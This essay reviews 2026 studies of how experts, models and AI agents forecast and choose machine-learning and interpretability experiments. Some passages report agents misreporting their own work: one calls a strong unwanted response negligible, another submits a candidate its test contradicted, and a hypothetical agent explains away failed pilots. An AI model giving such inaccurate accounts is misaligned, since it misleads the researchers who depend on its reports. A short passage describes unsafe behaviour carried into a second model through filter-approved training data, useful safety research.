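A forecaster with mediocre average accuracy can still be useful if they know which of their forecasts to trust. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, had experts and models predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models were right between 14% and 26% of the time. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they rated the result.

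Evidence on whether models are overconfident is mixed. Zheng and colleagues report that their models' confidence was a good guide to accuracy, but AI agents have been overconfident about their own work. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), results fell within the agent's predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time.

### What a forecaster's accuracy is worth

Suppose a team has time to try only one of two ideas, and the better one is worth 20 more weeks of work than the other. A forecaster who is right with probability *f* gains the team an average of (*f* − 0.5) × 20 weeks over a coin toss. If the team also runs a pilot that is right with probability *q*, and *q* is higher than *f*, the pilot adds an average of (*q* − *f*) × 20 weeks, before subtracting the time it takes to run. The table assumes a pilot that takes 3 weeks and is right 84% of the time.

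| Forecaster's accuracy | Gain over a coin toss | Further gain from the pilot, before its cost | Smallest difference in value that justifies the pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 weeks | 6.8 weeks | 8.8 weeks |
| 60% | 2 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 12.5 weeks |
| 77% | 5.4 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 43 weeks |

The team should run the pilot if its forecaster is right 50% or 60% of the time, but not if it is right 77% of the time. A pilot that was right only 70% of the time would not change the team's decision, because the team would follow the 77% forecaster whenever the two disagreed.

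Forecasts take so little time that even a weak one can be worthwhile. Five experts spending nine minutes each use 45 minutes in total, and their vote would be worth a fifth of a week even at 51% accuracy. However, it is hard to know whether their accuracy is 51% or 49%.

The table probably understates the value of forecasters somewhat, because they make more of their errors on close pairs, where a wrong choice does less harm. It also leaves out the benefit of knowing when to trust a forecast. Suppose the 77% forecaster is right 95% of the time on half the choices and 59% of the time on the rest, and knows which half is which. The team could then run the pilot only for the uncertain half. If the pilot is still right 84% of the time on those, the average gain after subtracting the time the pilot takes is 6.4 weeks, compared with 5.4 from the forecasts alone and 3.8 from running the pilot every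 time.

Errors add up over a longer list, as they do in successive halving. In a knockout tournament of 16 ideas, the best idea wins 35% of the time if the forecaster is right about each pair 77% of the time, and 13% of the time if the forecaster is right about each pair 60% of the time. With guessing, it wins 6% of the time. A team with that many candidates would do better to use the forecasts to make a shortlist and then run pilots on those ideas.

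#### Forecasts and pilots compared directly

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same sort of choice. They used 1,000 pairs of machine-learning programs, leaving out near-ties, and asked which one would lead to the better result after further development. Three frontier models that only read the code and earlier results were right between 64.7% and 67.4% of the time. An agent that could also run small experiments did much better:

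| Time limit for the pilot | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| 4 hours | 84.0% |

Most of the benefit came in the first five minutes of the pilot. If we count one pilot per comparison, a five-minute pilot is worthwhile when the better program is worth at least 45 more minutes of computing than the other. Extending the pilot to half an hour is worthwhile when the difference is at least about 10 hours, and extending it to four hours is worthwhile when the difference is at least about 280 hours.

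Shortening a pilot by testing on a sample of the data, or by removing the schedule that adjusts the learning rate during training, made the choice less reliable. Training for fewer rounds generally did not. These details may not carry over to interpretability, but a team can run the same check on pairs of finished projects to see which shortened version of the pilot would have identified the better project.

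### Forecasts of interpretability experiments

No published study seems to have checked the accuracy of forecasts about interpretability research. The closest is an Anthropic test of whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict if a particular edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. The tools made no difference. However, the agent was predicting how a model would behave, not whether a research method would work, which is what teams need to predict when choosing a project.

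A few individual predictions are on record. For example, Google DeepMind's team wrongly expected autoencoders to help probes work on unfamiliar data, as did Kantamneni and colleagues. But researchers are more likely to mention a prediction when the result surprises them, so these two errors are weak evidence of how often interpretability researchers are right.

The existing studies are most relevant to choices whose results can be scored, such as which of two probes will detect lies better on a given dataset. They are much less useful for deciding whether to spend six months on a new line of research, because no leaderboard records the results of such choices and there are far too few of them to train a model on.

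A team could measure its own accuracy, but it would need about 100 settled comparisons to reduce the margin of error to 10 points, which is just enough to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses at random. At one comparison a week, that would take about two years. The team could collect 100 forecasts of single experiments much sooner, since those often finish within a day, but someone who is good at forecasting them may not be good at choosing a line of research.

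## Trials of AI agents that choose experiments

Choosing experiments requires coming up with candidates and deciding what to try next as results arrive, as well as forecasting which of two ideas will work better. AI agents can now do all of this and run the experiments too, so researchers can give an agent a budget and measure what it achieves. Two such trials in October 2026 produced results that seem to conflict. In one, the best agent used its experiments more efficiently than human experts did. In the other, agents' rankings of their own experiments were not measurably better than the order in which they had written the experiments down.

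### A fixed problem with a quick score

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same eight machine-learning problems, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Participants, whether models or people, only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so participants' programming skill should make little difference. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. Participants could see a score on validation data after each experiment, but the final score came from test data they never saw.

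The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature before starting. None were allowed to use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

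The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores, since the expert and the model rarely finish with the same one. The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach that score divided by the time the model took. If the expert finishes with 1.0 after 40 hours and the model reaches 1.0 after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2, whatever the model does with its remaining time. If the model finishes below the expert after 40 hours, with a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one problem and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

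Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needs about 17 hours to match what an expert achieves in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, most of which was salary. Claude Fable 5.1 came next at about 1.7, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts.

The intervals are wide because there are only eight problems and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one problem to another. A team can't assume that Opus 5.5 would be 2.3 times as efficient on its own problem. But the baseline is demanding, since the multiplier compares a model's average attempt with the best of about three experts.

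A large multiplier doesn't mean a much better final result. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. This is probably because scores rise slowly late in a project, so a model that is slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

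The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human attempts, the expert began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway. Neither the models nor the experts submitted anything with a component new to the literature.

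#### Ranking candidates before running them

Some agents explicitly rank their candidate experiments first. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, describe a system in which a language model compares proposals in pairs on three criteria and converts the comparisons into scores from 0 to 1. The priority of a proposal is

(*I* + *βG* + *γU*) / (1 + *β* + *γ*)

where *I* is the expected immediate improvement, *G* is how much the result would reduce uncertainty about what to pursue next, and *U* is the value of the follow-up experiments it would make possible. The system adjusts the weights *β* and *γ* as it goes. Suppose a safe proposal scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three criteria, and an exploratory one scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. With both weights at 0.2, the safe proposal wins by 0.61 to 0.47. With both at 1, the exploratory one wins by 0.57 to 0.37.

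On 30 machine-learning tasks, JANUS scored about 2 points higher than OpenAI's coding agent Codex when both used the same underlying model (46.9 to 44.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol). JANUS also learns from its past experiments, so its ranking of experiments may not explain the whole difference. But on three further tasks, versions that pursued only immediate improvement or only exploration did worse than the full system. In one of these tasks, the full system explored more at the beginning and less as its budget ran out, in line with the theory of bandit problems.

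### An open question

All of these agents had a score to improve. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, instead gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, with their code, and let the models decide what was worth testing. The papers were so new that little follow-up work existed. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team of several copies, and proposed five cheap experiments each time. The provider refused one request, which left 83 sets of proposals and 415 experiments.

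Before any of the five experiments ran, the agent stated what result would count as a pass for each, estimated the probability of a pass, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Another agent then attempted all five, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU. This made it possible to learn what the low-ranked ideas would produce, which usually stays unknown because rejected ideas are not run. Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment was valid and how valuable it was, and two other AI judges searched for similar earlier work.

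The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, only 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. A set of five experiments by an agent working alone cost about $15 in total for model calls and computing, or $3 per experiment.

The agents were less good at choosing among their proposals. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it was the favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the agent had written first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), so ranking the proposals may have helped somewhat or done slight harm.

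Kanke also tested whether an agent's preparation improved its forecasts. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for simply forecasting the average pass rate on the other papers. But a new copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five descriptions did about as well. The average of six models' forecasts scored 0.179, so a team that wants a forecast could ask several models instead of having one prepare at length.

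Whether an experiment passed depended heavily on the threshold its agent set. For example, four sets included the same test of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, but the three experiments whose agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, while the one whose agent had required 8 failed. Half of the sound experiments that didn't pass still gave informative evidence, so a team that drops every line of research whose pilot misses its threshold would throw away useful results.

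### How both results can hold

In *TasteVal*, a poor choice wastes an hour or two, and the agent soon sees the mistake in its score. If one idea in five improves the score, even an agent that tries ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one improvement. In *rTaste*, the agents had to rank everything before seeing any results, and no score defined what was valuable.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people, while Kanke compared each agent's ranking with the order in which it had written its ideas. An agent that thinks of its best idea first has little to gain from ranking. *rTaste* had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would rank their own proposals any better. All its judgments of value came from models that had seen the experiments' results.

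On four of their problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the agent had to work out its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. A drop is what one would expect if agents depend on quick scores, but with only four problems it could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version. The older Claude Opus 4.5 usually made its own test set out of the training data, and its scores on that set often predicted the real scores poorly. Interpretability teams that use a proxy task also risk that its results will poorly predict the ones they care about.

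### Choosing a project's next direction

Trials like these cover experiments that take hours. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (November 2026) studied a decision closer to choosing a line of research. They gave eight models the goal and results of a machine-learning project, along with two possible next directions. The project's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs, drawn from 19 papers, in both orders.

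When shown each pair in both orders, the models chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random answers. They chose the other direction both times in 15% to 36% of pairs, and changed their answer with the order in the rest. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so random answers would have scored 50%.

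Trehan and Chopra don't score disagreement with the authors as a mistake, because authors may recommend whatever they already plan to do and the other direction could be better. Agreement doesn't necessarily show good judgment either, since a rule that picked whichever option was worded more like the project description would have matched the authors in 80% of pairs, more often than any model did. The clearest finding is that models share preferences. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the direction the authors didn't recommend, so a team that asks several models for advice shouldn't treat their answers as independent.

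### Agents that study a model's internals

#### Finding a dictionary entry

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on an interpretability task where each measurement is quick. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and has to find which of the 131,072 entries in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B best represents it. It writes test sentences, sees which entries respond to them, and repeats this as often as it likes before submitting one entry. Experts chose a reference entry for each of the 20 concepts.

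| Measure | Best agent | Expert entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How strongly the entry responds, relative to the rest of the dictionary | 75.4 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How well it steers the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different agent led on each of the three measures, and Kimi K3 had the best overall score. The steering scores were low partly because the agents' tool showed how entries responded to text but didn't let them try steering, while some of the expert entries came from a public list of steering examples. An agent that could test its candidates by steering might close some of the gap.

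The agents often designed their experiments well. While looking for an entry about cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded to sentences about cats and also to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the entry detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. The agents had more trouble interpreting results. When looking for an entry for Portuguese, Opus 5 tested its candidate on a Portuguese sentence and an English translation. The candidate responded more strongly to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 chose an entry for clinical symptoms that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and described that response as negligible.

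Agents that ran more experiments didn't reliably score higher. Opus 5 tested about 80 candidates per concept and Kimi K3 about 32, but their overall scores were nearly the same. A team that delegates pilot experiments to an agent should read the raw measurements as well as the agent's conclusion.

#### Reproducing claims and proposing hypotheses

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system for interpretability research in which separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. The system can use a map of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 standard methods, and it runs a small sanity check before each full experiment.

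Researchers tested how reliably Mechanist carries out experiments by giving it claims from 16 recent interpretability papers and asking it to design and run its own tests, without access to the papers or their code. Three human experts scored its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on these, roughly 9 to 13 points above Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. On safety papers, Mechanist scored only 67%, and Claude Code scored 48%.

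The evidence that Mechanist chooses good hypotheses is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol rated Mechanist's hypotheses as more novel, important and testable than those of other systems, but did so before anyone had tested them. Si and colleagues found that such ratings of AI-written ideas dropped sharply after researchers carried out the ideas.

Mechanist has produced at least one result that a safety team would want to follow up. It trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a second model on them. The second model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that included images, compared with 18.3% when the safe answers came from an ordinary model. A few successful case studies can't show how often the system picks a worthwhile question. Wang and colleagues recommend that people set its goals and criteria.

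#### Does choosing the experiments help?

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent that chose its own experiments with the same model given a fixed set of results. On six tasks from published papers, both had to explain what each component of a known circuit does. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran about 14 experiments per component and revised its hypotheses as it went. Its explanations matched the published ones about as often as the explanations based on the fixed results.

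The test couldn't reliably have detected a benefit from the agent's choices, so this result doesn't show that they added nothing. When asked directly, Claude could recite the published circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, down to the numbers of individual attention heads. It could also guess plausible explanations for other tasks without running any experiments. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. One head that researchers had labelled as attending to the previous word gave that word the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples.

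Haklay and colleagues tried a measure that doesn't need published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group together heads that can be swapped. Neither approach was consistently better on this measure either.

To test whether an agent chooses interpretability experiments well, researchers would need questions whose answers it can't have read, as in *TasteVal*, and a way to check the answers that doesn't rely on earlier opinion. Models trained to have a hidden flaw come close to this, since whoever trained them knows the answer.

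### What cheap pilots change

In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. They also had more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention.

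Lowering the cost of a pilot doesn't greatly change which lines are worth piloting. The pilot in the earlier example passes 80% of live lines and 10% of dead ones. At a cost of 3, it is worth running if the line's chance of success is between about 10% and 59%. If an agent cuts the cost to 0.3, the range widens to 6–65%. Even a free pilot would be useful only between 5% and 66%, because outside that range its result isn't reliable enough to change the decision.

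A much bigger change is that a team can afford to pilot a hundred ideas instead of five. Suppose each of the 100 ideas has a 5% chance of being live. On average, 4 live ideas and 9.5 dead ones will pass. At $3 each, the cost of an experiment in *rTaste*, the pilots would cost $300, but somebody then has to work out which of the 13 or 14 passes are real.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) checked 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people, by examining and rerunning the code. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem, often a mundane one such as a missing package. A human check took 2.2 hours on average. At that rate, checking the passes would take about 30 hours, or roughly $3,500 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for experts. Small pilots may be quicker to check than whole projects, but checking them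 would probably still cost several times as much as running them.

Agents can do some of the checking. An automated checker built by Bai and colleagues found 67 of the 87 problems that people had found, plus 51 that they had missed. It had access to the code and could run it, and versions without these abilities agreed with people much less often. A second pilot can also help show which lines of research are worth continuing, but if the same model runs both pilots, it may well make the same mistake twice.

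### When an agent does a pilot badly

A team seldom discovers that it has wrongly rejected a good idea. Delegating pilots to an agent may make this more common, because the agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. Wang and colleagues also gave their 16 claims to a research system called AI Scientist, which did even worse than Claude Code. They attribute this mainly to problems such as missing software and unusual dataset layouts, which used up the system's fixed budget.

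Such trouble would presumably also spoil pilots of new ideas, and the effect could be large. Suppose it lowers the chance that a live line passes an agent's pilot from 80% to 50%, while dead lines pass as often as before. In the earlier example, where a line has a 20% chance of being live, this would nearly halve the pilot's value. A failed line's chance of being live would also rise from 5% to 12%. The team would see only an ordinary negative result, perhaps with a plausible explanation of why the idea didn't work.

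Rechecking a few failures at random probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because about 88 of the 100 long shots would fail and only 2 or 3 of those would be live. Including some pilots whose answers the team already knows would be more efficient. For example, the agent could train a probe for a concept that other researchers have detected easily. If it reports finding nothing in such a pilot, the team has reason to doubt its other negative results.

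Agents differ in reliability, so a team can also check a pilot by giving it to another model. Two models carried out the experiments in *rTaste*, and the auditors judged 18% of Claude Opus 5.5's experiments unsound, compared with 3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

### Choosing the questions

When pilots take few resources, a team's results depend more on which ideas it thinks of testing. Agents propose many experiments, but these tend to be similar. In *rTaste*, 44% of the experiments appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone, and only about 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, all wrote the same experiment first. If many interpretability teams took their ideas from the same few models, the field would pursue fewer lines of research than it does now, however many pilots it ran.

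Companies seem to have left the choice of experiments to people, at least until recently. Kanke cites a 2026 report by METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. The report looked at agents inside four frontier laboratories and found no evidence that any of the laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. It covered February and March, before most of the models in these trials came out.
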